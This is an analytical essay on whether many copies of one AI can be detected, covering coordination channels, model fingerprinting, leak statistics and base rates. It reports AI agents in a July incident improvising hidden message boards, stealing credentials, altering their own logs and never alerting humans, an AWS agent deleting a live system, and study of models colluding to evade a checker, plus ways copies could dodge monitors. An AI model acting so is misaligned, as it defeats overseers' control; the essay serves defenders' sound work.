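GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had no single server to seize, because each infected computer kept a list of others and passed orders and updates to them. It used calculated addresses as a backup. In June 2014, the FBI and police in other countries attacked both channels at once. Researchers fed the infected computers false lists that led to sinkholes, and a US court ordered the backup addresses redirected. The US authorities estimated that the network had included between 500,000 and a million computers. A new version of the software appeared within weeks, and the Russian whom American prosecutors named as the network's administrator was never arrested.

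Distributing the channel made these takedowns slower and more expensive, but not impossible. The infected computers still had to find one another, and defenders could study the software that contained the rules for doing so.

AI agents have an advantage over bots here because they can devise new channels, rather than using only those a programmer planned. OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, and the agents in the investigators' records started running at about 21:00 the next day. Within 20 hours, some of them were using a different method to communicate through the new package store. When OpenAI shut everything down on 20 July, its staff had to disable 311 separate sections of the store that agents had used for messages.

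However, a newly invented channel is useful only if other copies can find it. Agents that haven't agreed on a meeting place have to look where a similar agent would probably look, and a defender can look there too. Traffic also tends to concentrate on channels that are easy to find. In July the agents had several ways to communicate, including a board about five hours older than the main one, but OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the messages they sent through the package store up to 13 July.

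Closing a channel also destroys whatever the copies stored there, unless they saved it elsewhere. They can open another channel within a day, but they may have to repeat weeks of work. A defender has to weigh that setback against what further watching might reveal, as police do when they decide whether to arrest a suspect or keep listening to his phone.

Removing the coordinators may be less effective than removing the memory. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because something outside the test ended them. They included all the central coordinators that the investigators had identified, and the attack declined sharply. But so many ordinary agents also stopped that the decline doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered.

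### Copies that never exchange a message

Copies of one model may not need to communicate to coordinate. If they have the same weights and face the same situation, they may make the same decision independently, and a defender would then have no message to intercept.

People can coordinate without communicating, to some extent. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking 42 people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner they couldn't talk to. Thirty-six said heads, so two people drawn at random from that group would match with a probability of about (36/42)² + (6/42)² = 0.76. Schelling's explanation was that some options, now called focal points, stand out, and everyone expects everyone else to notice them.

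Copies of a model should find this easier than strangers do. With identical input and no randomness, they would in principle give identical answers. In practice, most services add some randomness and each instance has a different context, so their answers can differ. If each of 300 copies independently chose the obvious option 99% of the time, all 300 would choose it only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). On average, though, 297 would choose it, which would be enough for many purposes.

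Olli Järviniemi's *Subversion via Focal Points* (2025) tested whether this could help models evade supervision. Two isolated instances of a model wrote instructions, one for an AI that writes programs and the other for an AI that checks them. Their goal was to get one deliberately flawed program past the checker while the checker still caught the flawed programs in a test set. To do this, they had to choose the same secret signal without communicating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom succeeded, mainly because its two instances chose different signals, but they sometimes agreed on one that wasn't obvious. That model dates from February 2025, and newer ones may do better.

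The ExploitGym agents provide some less controlled evidence, since similar agents with similar problems came up with similar solutions. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had already started one by a different method. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently.

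But the details differed. One called its folder a mailbox and the other called it an inbox. The first mailbox never received a message. The agent with the inbox soon tried to reply to another agent where it expected that agent's inbox to be, and found no inbox there. Mailboxes became common only after agents announced them and others copied the idea.

The agents' shared training complicates this evidence. OpenAI says that the agents behind the July board were trained while the earlier boards existed. It had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks their habit of improvising channels developed from that. Some of what looked like coincidence in July may therefore have been behavior the model had learned months earlier. This makes little difference to a defender, because copies that had all learned the same trick would still use it without needing to discuss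 it.

Coordination without messages has a firmer limit, because identical copies can draw the same conclusion from what they all know but can't know what only one of them has found out. The Hugging Face credentials that one agent found on 10 July were long strings of random characters, so the other agents couldn't have guessed them, however similar they were to the first. The same applies to which server is open today, which jobs are finished and how much money is left.

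Copies could start with a shared plan or secret, as members of a gang might, so that they needed fewer messages later. But the plan would be in every copy's context or files, so a defender who captured one copy could learn it, as FireEye learned Srizbi's rule. The plan would also become less useful as events departed from it.

### What silence costs

An AI could reduce its exposure by dividing its copies into groups that share nothing with one another, as underground organisations divide their members into cells. Suppose that 300 agents form *m* equal groups, each with its own memory store, and that every group needs the same discoveries. A defender who finds one store exposes 300/*m* agents, but the agents have to make each discovery *m* times, once in each group.

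| Separate groups | Agents exposed when one store is found | Times the agents must make each discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 |

The two numbers always multiply to 300, so a tenfold reduction in exposure requires ten times the work. The real relationship is probably less exact, because some groups would never make the discovery and others might need only part of it. Separate groups would also need separate sources of money.

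The July agents illustrate how much extra work isolated groups might have to do. About a day after the founder asked for Hugging Face credentials, an agent found some that worked, and hundreds of agents then benefited from that search. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They also found much duplicated and conflicting work, so isolated groups would lose somewhat less than if the agents had worked together perfectly.

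Copies could also keep a shared store but put less in it. File fragments made up about 87% of the entries on the board between 7 and 13 July, and the traffic would have been much less conspicuous without them. The credentials that opened the way into Hugging Face took up very little space, so an adversary could give up most of its traffic and still share its most valuable findings. However, an access log would still link every copy that used the store.

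How useful shared state is as an identity anchor therefore depends largely on how long the job takes. The credential theft that Google described took less than six hours, and a group of agents could do something similar with a short plan and almost no shared memory. A project that lasts for months needs a shared store that lasts as long, which gives investigators far more time to find it, although a store on a private machine might stay hidden throughout.

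## Are many copies of one AI easier to detect than a crowd of people?

Copies of an AI would have the same weights even if they exchanged no messages and stored no shared data. If the weights give every copy the same habits, an investigator might be able to link a thousand accounts that have never been in contact. That wouldn't work with a thousand people, since each has their own habits. However, someone in a group that large will eventually tell an outsider about it, which may not be true of copies.

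### How recognisable a model's writing is

A model fingerprint is a set of patterns in text, choices or timing that show which model produced an output. Researchers usually measure it with a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to guess which of several known models produced a new output.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues gave the same prompts to five chatbots, including 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Claude. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they shuffled the words in every answer and trained a new classifier, it was still right 88.9% of the time. Much of the difference between the chatbots is therefore in which words they use. Claude, for example, used "the" and "and" less often than the other four.

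The copies of one model also resemble each other closely. Sun and colleagues ran a single model at five temperatures, which control how randomly it chooses words. A classifier identified the right temperature only 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Copies with different settings would therefore still look much the same.

Related models are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 59.8% of the time when distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5 (25% for guessing). Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested newer models with a simpler classifier. It was right 81.4% of the time with eight models from eight families (12.5% for guessing), but only 61% to 72% of the time with pairs of Llama models (50% for guessing).

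How well the classifier works also depends on the task. In one test, it recognised 88% of creative writing pieces but only 36% of texts that a model had produced by rewriting something it was given. An agent that types commands or fills in forms may have even less room for a personal style.

### Recognising an agent by what it does

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on 14 models looked things up on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon while a script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and their timing. A classifier identified the model behind each session with an average F1 score of 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered both by missing a model's sessions and by assigning it another model's. The score was 0.27 after the first ten recorded events and 0.56 after fifty,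 so an agent on a short visit is hard to recognise.

The result also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what happens between steps. A classifier trained to recognise models in one harness did little better than chance when the same models ran in another. When trained on examples from both harnesses, it scored between 0.74 and 0.81. Part of a model's apparent fingerprint therefore comes from the harness, and two copies of the same model may run in different harnesses.

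In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested attacking agents running on 15 models. They built honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders set up for intruders to break into. Before the agents could collect the passwords, they had to supply information, such as the name of the model they were running on and an entry for an operator's log.

Most of the agents gave their real names. Many also gave false ones, but the first plausible name was correct in 84% to 90% of attacks, depending on the decoy. From the writing alone, a classifier picked the right model in 45% of attacks on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for guessing. Using the writing whenever an agent gave no plausible name raised the share of correct identifications to between 90% and 92%. In 92% of attacks, separate tests of how the software handled delays and passwords identified which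 of four harnesses was in use.

Pasquini and colleagues also cite a system called Trace, which used typed commands to recognise the model family behind an attack in 98% of sessions. It had to distinguish among only seven models, all attacking in the same scenario.

A network operator may be able to do something similar without seeing any text. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that a classifier applied to encrypted traffic identified with 86.7% accuracy which of 50 agent applications was running.

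These experiments show an advantage for the defender. Anyone who can run a model can let it attack a copy of their own systems to learn how it behaves, and what they learn applies to every other copy of the model. This doesn't work with a gang of people, because investigators can't use one captured member's handwriting to recognize the handwriting of the rest.

Copies of one AI will probably also react alike to a trick meant to identify them. In a side experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, five models attacked a decoy that asked for the model's name as part of an ordinary connection, and they gave their own name in 14 of 15 attacks. When the decoy instead contained a hidden instruction telling any AI to identify itself, none of 30 attacks produced a true name. A defender can find out in an afternoon which trick works. However, a trick that fails on one copy will probably fail on all of them,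 while a crowd of people usually includes someone careless enough to fall for it.

### Mistakes in common

Teachers catch copying by looking for pupils with the same wrong answers, and an investigator could check AI accounts the same way. But different models also make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrong. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, did so 99.87% of the time, although nobody has publicly reported a connection between them. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

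*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had been guessing among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did.

A shared mistake is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all models make some of the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing how often two models share a wrong answer with the rate expected from the other models. An investigator would have to make a similar correction, since two accounts that misread the same confusing web page may have nothing in common except that both are AI.

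Unusual judgements reveal more about which model made them than common ones do. *Machine individuality* (2026) compared how models rate words on various scales. The largest part of the variation, 32.1%, was common to all the models, but each model also had peculiarities that were consistent across scales. If the same holds for agents, several odd choices together would be better evidence of a shared model than one common error.

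### Finding the group before its members

Investigators don't always need to know which model they are dealing with. Social media researchers have long looked for accounts that behave too much alike, whoever runs them. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method. The researcher picks a type of behaviour, such as the images an account posts or the order of its hashtags, and connects accounts that share it. Then the researcher removes the weak connections and examines the remaining groups. The paper applies this method to American elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and attempts to manipulate cryptocurrency prices.

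Groups of matching accounts stand out because chance matches are scattered. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, and any two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some rare pattern. Of the roughly 50 million pairs, about 50 will match by chance, and most of those will have no account in common. If 300 copies of one AI all show the pattern, they produce 44,850 matching pairs, all within one group. Human volunteers working from the same instructions would match each other less closely, because people run late, make spelling mistakes and lose interest.

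Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes a commercial example reported by the security company Cequence. In September 2026, a large consumer platform launched a personal AI agent. The next day, automated traffic labelled as coming from an ordinary desktop browser began appearing on a large phone carrier's websites. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The automated visitors signed in, passed the extra security checks, looked at bills and put phones into shopping baskets.

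Then a new version of the browser came out. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, while the share of disguised traffic using it went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours. People update their browsers at different times, but a company that runs thousands of browsers in the cloud updates them together.

No single session would have revealed this. If customers had updated at a steady pace, about one in seven would have had the new version after two days. A session with the new version would then be about seven times as likely to come from the agent traffic as from the same number of customers, which is weak evidence. But the chance that ten unrelated customers all had the new version would be (1/7)¹⁰, or about one in 280 million. To use this evidence, a defender first needs some way to sort sessions into groups.

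Cequence sells protection against bots, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked its figures. If the figures are right, the case shows how easily a fleet of agents can be detected when they share an operator. But a shared operator doesn't mean the agents share a purpose. The traffic probably came from many unconnected customers who had sent their new assistant to check their phone bills. More than 270,000 of the transactions were classified as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring. An analyst who treated the agents as one adversary would have been wrong.

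Zohaib Ahmed runs Resemble AI, another company that sells detection tools. He says in Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* that many sessions behaving the same way or pursuing one goal could signal a swarm. A shared goal is better evidence of coordination than a shared browser version, but thousands of people also share a goal when concert tickets go on sale.

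### A model has many users

The carrier's difficulty applies to every model fingerprint. Suppose that an AI adversary runs 1,000 hostile sessions on a popular model, and that the model also handles 10 million legitimate sessions in the same period. Even a perfect fingerprint, one that never mistook another model for this one, would leave odds of

1,000 : 10,000,000 = 1 : 10,000

that a session with the fingerprint was hostile. An investigator who opened a file on each would open 10,000 innocent ones for every hostile one. The fingerprint would be about as useful as knowing the make of a getaway car.

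A classifier that identifies models by their fingerprints also normally has to choose from the models it knows, and that list may be incomplete. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training examples, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A defender could avoid this by first checking whether a session comes from any known model, but Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their classifier was only moderately good at this. On three of the four sets of tasks, it did worse than chance at detecting that Seed-2.0-Lite was unknown to it, even though this was the model it recognised best when it had examples.

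An adversary could even leave another model's fingerprint. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cites work in which a weaker model was tuned to imitate another model's fingerprint, and warns that similar behaviour doesn't prove that two models share the same weights. False identification can also happen unintentionally. In the honeypot tests, agents built on 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be an old version of Claude. A defender who trusted those claims would wrongly blame Anthropic's retired models for attacks by other models.

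One actor may also use several models. OpenAI's agents ran on two models in July, so an analyst who sorted the intruders at Hugging Face by fingerprint could have reported two groups. For these reasons, Pasquini and colleagues say they aim to identify *what* is carrying out an attack and leave open *who* is behind it.

### What happens when the copies vary

An adversary doesn't have to let all its copies write in their natural style. Several of the studies tested what remains of a fingerprint after someone changes the text or behaviour.

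| Test | Score before the change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Five chatbots' answers (Sun and colleagues) | 97.1% | 91.4% when paraphrased, 58.1% when summarised |
| Eight models' answers (Modarres and colleagues) | 81.4% | 71.9% when paraphrased, 55.9% with further changes |
| Six attacking models told to give a false name, judged by their writing (Pasquini and colleagues) | 81% | 77% |
| Fourteen models shopping online (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.44 with the old classifier, 0.96 with a retrained one |

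All the scores are still far above chance, so rewriting the text once doesn't remove the fingerprint. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports a similar result for another method of comparing texts. Rewriting one model's answers lowered their similarity to its original fingerprint only from 0.954 to 0.948. For a model that had learned from another model's output, the similarity fell from 0.923 to between 0.885 and 0.893. But these scores don't show how many models a defender could still have told apart.

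The last row of the table shows that the classifier failed when the agents' behaviour changed, and recovered fully once it had examples of the new behaviour. The researchers could get those examples because they were running the agents themselves. Sun and colleagues had the same advantage, since they trained their classifiers on rewritten text. A defender facing a real adversary would have to guess how it had changed its copies, or wait for enough attacks to learn from. If the adversary changes its copies faster than the defender can collect examples, 0.44 is the more realistic figure.

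Pasquini and colleagues had designed their combined test to accept any plausible name, so its accuracy fell from 95% to 8% when the agents gave the false names in the third row. They then changed the rule to accept a name only if they had samples of that model's writing to compare, and accuracy rose to 79%. All six models had been in the training examples, doing the same kind of task, so an unfamiliar attacker would probably be harder to recognise.

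Short texts are a bigger problem for the defender, because an agent that writes little and disguises what it writes leaves almost nothing to compare. With all the changes applied, Modarres and colleagues correctly identified which of eight models had written a 50-word extract only 22% to 27% of the time.

An adversary can also build new servers and accounts for each operation, so addresses from one attack don't help defenders detect the next. But copies may build them the same way every time. Bollinger and colleagues list such habits, for example a preference for certain web domains or a default cloud company, and rate them as a trace of medium value. They rate inhuman speed and round-the-clock activity low, because an agent can easily imitate a human pace. The specialists they interviewed thought the most reliable behavioural signs were in an agent's output, for example when the agent does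 far more than its task requires or applies the skill of a state's hackers to a trivial target. These signs might reveal that an AI is involved, but they wouldn't show which one.

### People talk

A large human conspiracy has a different problem, because any member may confess, boast, fall out with the others or sell the story. Suppose that each of *N* people leaks at an average rate of *p* per year, and that nobody's decision affects anybody else's. The expected number of leaks in *t* years is *pNt*, and the chance of at least one is

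1 − e^(−*pNt*)

If 1,000 people share a secret for five years, and each is discreet enough to leak only once in a thousand years on average (a rate of 0.001 per year), *pNt* is 5 and the chance that the secret comes out is 99.3%.

The physicist David Robert Grimes used a model of this kind in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to argue that a faked Moon landing, for instance, could not have stayed secret. He estimated a rate of about four leaks per million people per year from three real cases that had become public: the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee experiment, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence from the FBI. At that rate, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would have only a 2% chance of a leak in five years, so the model gives little reason to expect that conspiracies of moderate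 size will be exposed.

Critics object that all three cases came to light and that the calculation can't include conspiracies nobody has discovered, which would make the estimated rate too high. But Grimes also counted very large numbers of people as being in on the secret, many of whom probably knew little, which would make the rate too low. With three cases and errors in both directions, the true rate could easily be ten times higher or lower. Even so, a secret is more likely to get out when more people know it and when they keep it for longer.

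The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to report the scheme. That is roughly true of a thousand employees with different values, finances and families, but it's a poor assumption for a thousand copies of one model, which have the same dispositions and may all be reading similar instructions. If one copy doesn't report the scheme, the others probably won't either.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is a "talker", whose copies each leak at a rate of 0.01 per year, and a 90% chance that its copies never leak. The average rate is still 0.001 per year, as before. If the model is a talker, at least one of a thousand copies is practically certain to leak within five years; otherwise, none will.

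| A group of 1,000 over five years | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| People who decide independently, at a rate of 0.001 | 99.3% |
| People who decide independently, at Grimes's estimated rate | 2% |
| Copies of a model that has a 10% chance of being a talker | 10% |
| Copies that always do exactly the same, at a rate of 0.001 | 0.5% |

In the last row, a thousand copies are no more likely to leak than one person is, because they amount to one decision.

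The nearest thing to real evidence is the July message board, where over 90% of the 533 active agents joined the attack and none is known to have tried to alert a human. If 533 people had decided independently and none had raised the alarm, each person's chance of raising it would probably be below about 0.6%. But these agents were copies, most of them running on one model, so the result is closer to a single observation repeated 533 times. With another model, or the same one given different instructions, all 533 might have raised the alarm.

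If a developer could make a model reliably report such schemes, every copy would have the same tendency, which nobody can train into a thousand employees. A conspiracy of copies would then be much more likely to leak than one of people. The developer could also test for this tendency in advance by putting the model in the same tempting situation thousands of times. None of this would help against an adversary that had retrained the weights or chosen another model.

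Copies may also be easier to question than people. Pasquini and colleagues kept the context of their attacking agents after each attack and asked them, as their operator might, why they had acted as they did and whether they had suspected a trap. Police who seized a machine with its weights and context intact could in principle ask the same question in a hundred ways, each time to a copy with no memory of the other attempts. A human prisoner would remember earlier interviews and could stick to a story. The police would still learn only what was in the copy's context, and they couldn't be sure that its answers were true.

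The greatest change may come when people use AI to replace accomplices. If three people direct a scheme and AI copies do the work of 997 others, only those three people can talk. At a leak rate of 0.001 per person per year, the chance of a leak within five years is 1 − e^(−0.015), or 1.5%, compared with 99.3% for a thousand people. The copies leave logs, payments and perhaps a fingerprint, but investigators lose nearly all their potential informers.

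### Which crowd is easier to find

Copies of one AI are easier to find than people when the copies act for a long time, run in the same harness, and use a model that few others use. For example, if an adversary had modified its own weights and only 500 legitimate sessions looked similar, 1,000 hostile sessions would make up two thirds of the matches. The first victim would have no earlier examples for comparison, but it could record the attack. With the method of Pasquini and colleagues, a defender can add a new model to its collection from a few recorded attacks without retraining anything, so the second victim might recognise the intruder even if nobody knew its name.

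A crowd of people is easier to detect than many copies of one AI when the copies run briefly on a popular model, through ordinary software, and do work that leaves little text. An investigator can learn almost nothing from ten clicks by a model with ten million other sessions, whereas a thousand people doing the same job would have faces, phones and friends. People are also easier to detect if the scheme has to stay secret for years, unless the copies' model tends to reveal secrets.

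Between these extremes, a fingerprint is mainly useful for narrowing down sessions already linked by other evidence, such as a stolen key or a shared storage account. If an investigator has 40 suspicious accounts and 38 show the same unusual habits, the other two may belong to bystanders.

A fingerprint can also help identify whom to ask. If Hugging Face's staff had recognised an OpenAI model on 16 July, they could have called OpenAI four days before the two companies made the match. But about 95% of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, which only OpenAI could run. Outsiders therefore had no samples to recognise it by, although recognising it would have established who was responsible.

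## Can watching what is done replace knowing who does it?

Fingerprints, payment records and shared storage all help establish who is acting. A defender can also look only at what is done, without trying to identify who did it. Identity-based screening means deciding whether to allow or investigate something based on who is asking, while content-based screening means deciding based on what someone asks, sends, buys or does.

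An accident in December 2025 shows why the second kind can be necessary. Bollinger and colleagues recount that an AI coding agent at Amazon Web Services, assigned a routine bug fix, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent had legitimate access, so it would have passed an identity check. A check on the action might have stopped it, because most companies would want a person to confirm the deletion of a live system.

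### How a screen decides

Defenders can inspect different things depending on the service they provide. An inference provider can read requests, answers and the commands an agent tries to run. A mail company can inspect messages, a bank can inspect payments, and a company that makes DNA to order can inspect the sequence requested.

The simplest screen is a hand-written rule, such as holding any large transfer to a new recipient. A classifier trained on harmless and hostile cases can instead give each new case a score, ideally the probability *p* that the case is hostile.

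The same action can deserve different scores in different circumstances. Bollinger and colleagues express this as *p*(*v* | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour *v* given the context π and the system's hidden properties θ. A defender can observe *v* and π, but not θ. In their example, backing up data during business hours is normal, but sending the same backup to an outside server at three in the morning should raise an alert.

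The defender then sets a threshold. Suppose that a mistaken intervention costs *C*, and that letting a hostile action through costs *H*. If intervening always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a missed attack does 999 times as much harm as a mistaken intervention, the defender should intervene whenever the probability of an attack is above one in a thousand. The threshold therefore depends on the intervention. Asking a customer to confirm a payment takes only a few seconds, so even a low probability can justify it. Closing the customer's account could ruin a business, so it requires a much higher probability. A service can also respond in intermediate ways, by delaying the action, refusing it, or passing it to a human reviewer.

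Refusing an action doesn't require a name. An AI that loses an account can open another one, but if it makes the same request again, it meets the same refusal. (It could also divide the request among many accounts so that each part looks harmless, which is a separate problem.)

### Why email filters began to read the message

Email companies faced senders with disposable identities long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s, they relied heavily on lists of servers known to send junk mail. Spammers moved to new servers, forged their addresses and later sent mail through other people's infected computers.

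In 2002, the programmer Paul Graham argued in an essay called *A Plan for Spam* that spammers could get around any other barrier, but they still had to deliver their message. His filter counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 junk messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. For a new message, it took the 15 most telling words and combined their probabilities. If two words each indicate junk with a probability of 90%, and they are independent, together they give

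(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 98.8%

Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 junk messages and flagged no real ones, although he tested it on his own mail.

Spammers responded by misspelling words and putting their text into pictures. Filters could keep up because users gave them a new example each time they marked a message as junk. But email companies never stopped looking at the sender, and they now consider both a message's content and its sender's reputation. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to prove which internet domain the mail comes from and to keep complaints low.

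Filtering spam is also easier than finding hostile AI for two reasons. Roughly half of all email is junk, so a filter has plenty to catch. And wrongly flagging a message usually does little harm, because it goes to a folder where the recipient can still read it.

### Starting with events and places

Activity-based intelligence postpones identification further. American analysts developed it during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan while looking for bomb-makers whose names they didn't know. They collected records of events in an area before deciding which ones mattered, and arranged them by place and time.

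For example, an aircraft might film a whole town for hours. If a roadside bomb went off, analysts could run the film backwards, follow a car from the site to the house it came from, and see which other cars had stopped there. A visit filmed days earlier that had seemed unimportant could become important after the explosion.

The analysts were still trying to get from an event to a person's name. Their method worked because a car can only be in one place at a time and its driver has to sleep somewhere. An AI agent's actions also have locations of a sort, such as servers and storage accounts. Hugging Face's staff took a similar approach in July when they reconstructed 17,600 actions by an intruder they couldn't name. Those events helped lead to an owner only because the agents had kept using the same storage account.

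### The dispute over mining for terrorists

Both precedents had plenty of events to start from. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government wanted to find terrorists before any event occurred, and considered searching large collections of personal data for signs of a plot. Jeff Jonas, a data scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that such searches would fail.

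Jonas and Harper distinguish subject-based analysis, which starts with a known person or thing and follows links to others, from pattern-based analysis, which starts with a statistical pattern and looks for anyone who fits it. They support subject-based analysis and say it could have disrupted the September 11 plot.

In late August 2001, the FBI began looking for two of the future 9/11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom US officials had already linked to al-Qaeda. Al-Hazmi's name and address had appeared in the San Diego telephone directory. He and another hijacker booked their flights with the same Visa card, and others in the group shared addresses, phone numbers and a frequent-flyer number. But the FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. Jonas and Harper think that a private investigator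 might easily have found both men.

They argue that pattern-based analysis works for credit card fraud because companies have many thousands of known examples a year to learn from, whereas major terrorist attacks are rare and each is different. Without examples, an agency can only look for unusual behaviour, and terrorists can avoid detection by acting normally. Most of the people it flags will be innocent, and investigating them takes time away from real leads. They also object that the search needs data on everybody.

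One of Jonas and Harper's examples is a list that Hank Asher, who owned a data company, made shortly after the September 11 attacks. He searched for people in the United States with characteristics that he thought might suggest a link to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion, and found 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. They emphasise that more than 99% of the list was wrong even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks.

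The same figures look better if the list is used to set priorities. One in 240 people on the list was a hijacker, compared with 19 in about 300 million people in the country, or one in 16 million. Someone on the list was therefore about 66,000 times as likely to be a hijacker as a random person in the country. Producing such a list on 10 September would have been remarkable, but Asher made his with hindsight, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have done so in advance.

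Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, answered Jonas and Harper before a Senate committee in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He accepted that a single test for something very rare produces mostly false alarms. In his example, 300 million people, including 3,000 terrorists, are screened with a test that is 99.9% accurate. The test flags 2,997 of the terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people.

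But he thought any sensible agency would use several tests in sequence. It would start with a group in which the targets were more common than in the general population, apply a cheap test, and use more expensive or intrusive tests only on those who remained. Someone flagged early would face another automated check, with no automatic penalty. In one of his examples, the first test searches all frequent-flyer accounts for shared ones, and the second keeps only those with some link to terrorism, such as a phone number that suspected terrorists had used.

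Taipale also said that rare attacks depend on more common activities, such as identity theft and buying weapons, and that an agency can learn patterns from these. Teams playing terrorists can supply more examples. He thought even attempts to avoid detection could be useful, and described British forces in Northern Ireland who set up a roadblock and then watched the side roads to see who turned off.

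His frequent-flyer example weakens the case for doing without identities. The first test finds a pattern, but the pattern is worth investigating only because the second test uses a phone number already connected with suspects.

### What changes when defenders can make their own examples

Jonas and Harper's best argument in 2006 was that there were too few examples of terrorist plots to learn what they look like, and nobody can stage a thousand real ones. That argument is much weaker when the adversary is an AI, because a developer can give a model a thousand hacking tasks in an afternoon and record every command. OpenAI's hacking test in July accidentally produced far more examples than that, with tens of thousands of agents working at once.

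These examples would still differ from a real attack in important ways. A defender can run only the models it has, and an adversary may be using a modified one. A classifier trained on one set of agents can also fail when the agents change their behaviour, as the online shopping classifier did. Generated examples therefore help most with attacks similar to those the defender thought to test.

Jonas and Harper's preferred alternative is also weaker against an AI with disposable accounts. It worked in theory for the 9/11 hijackers because they used their own names and shared cards and addresses, which such an AI need not do.

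Their point about acting normally still applies. One expert told Bollinger and colleagues that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into ordinary activity. But the July break-in had an equivalent of Taipale's roadblock, because agents put a great deal of effort into altering the logs of their own actions. A defender who kept a second copy of the logs could have compared the two. Few innocent users alter such logs, so a mismatch would have been suspicious, though it would not have revealed whose agents they were.

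Investigating false alarms also takes less work now, because AI models can read the logs, as one did for Hugging Face. This helps defenders handle false alarms, but the number of false alarms depends on a factor that generated examples don't change.

### A thousand hostile sessions in a billion

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly hostile before anyone applies a test. Suppose that an inference provider handles 1 billion sessions, 1,000 of which are hostile, so the base rate is one in a million. Its screen detects 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The provider would get

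1,000 × 0.99 = 990 true alerts

999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 false alerts

Only about one alert in a thousand would be real. If each alert took a person ten minutes to check, checking all of them would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 people. If the billion sessions all took place in a single week, the provider would need about 5,000 reviewers.

Better detection hardly helps, since catching every hostile session would add only ten true alerts. The false-alarm rate matters much more.

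| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False alerts | Share of all alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 91% |

To get about as many true alerts as false ones, the provider would need a false-alarm rate near one in a million. A test that is almost useless in one setting can work well in another with a different base rate. If half of 1,000 emails were junk, the original screen would catch 495 of the junk messages and wrongly flag at most one real message.

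Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to software that detects break-ins. He imagined a small office network that records a million log entries a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each affecting ten entries. Counting every ten entries as one event, two events in 100,000 are hostile. Even a detector that never missed a break-in would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be real, so nobody would care when one went off.

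Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a computer security officer will tolerate. Studies of people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. He also cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. An AI adversary could similarly set off harmless alerts until the reviewers stopped paying attention.

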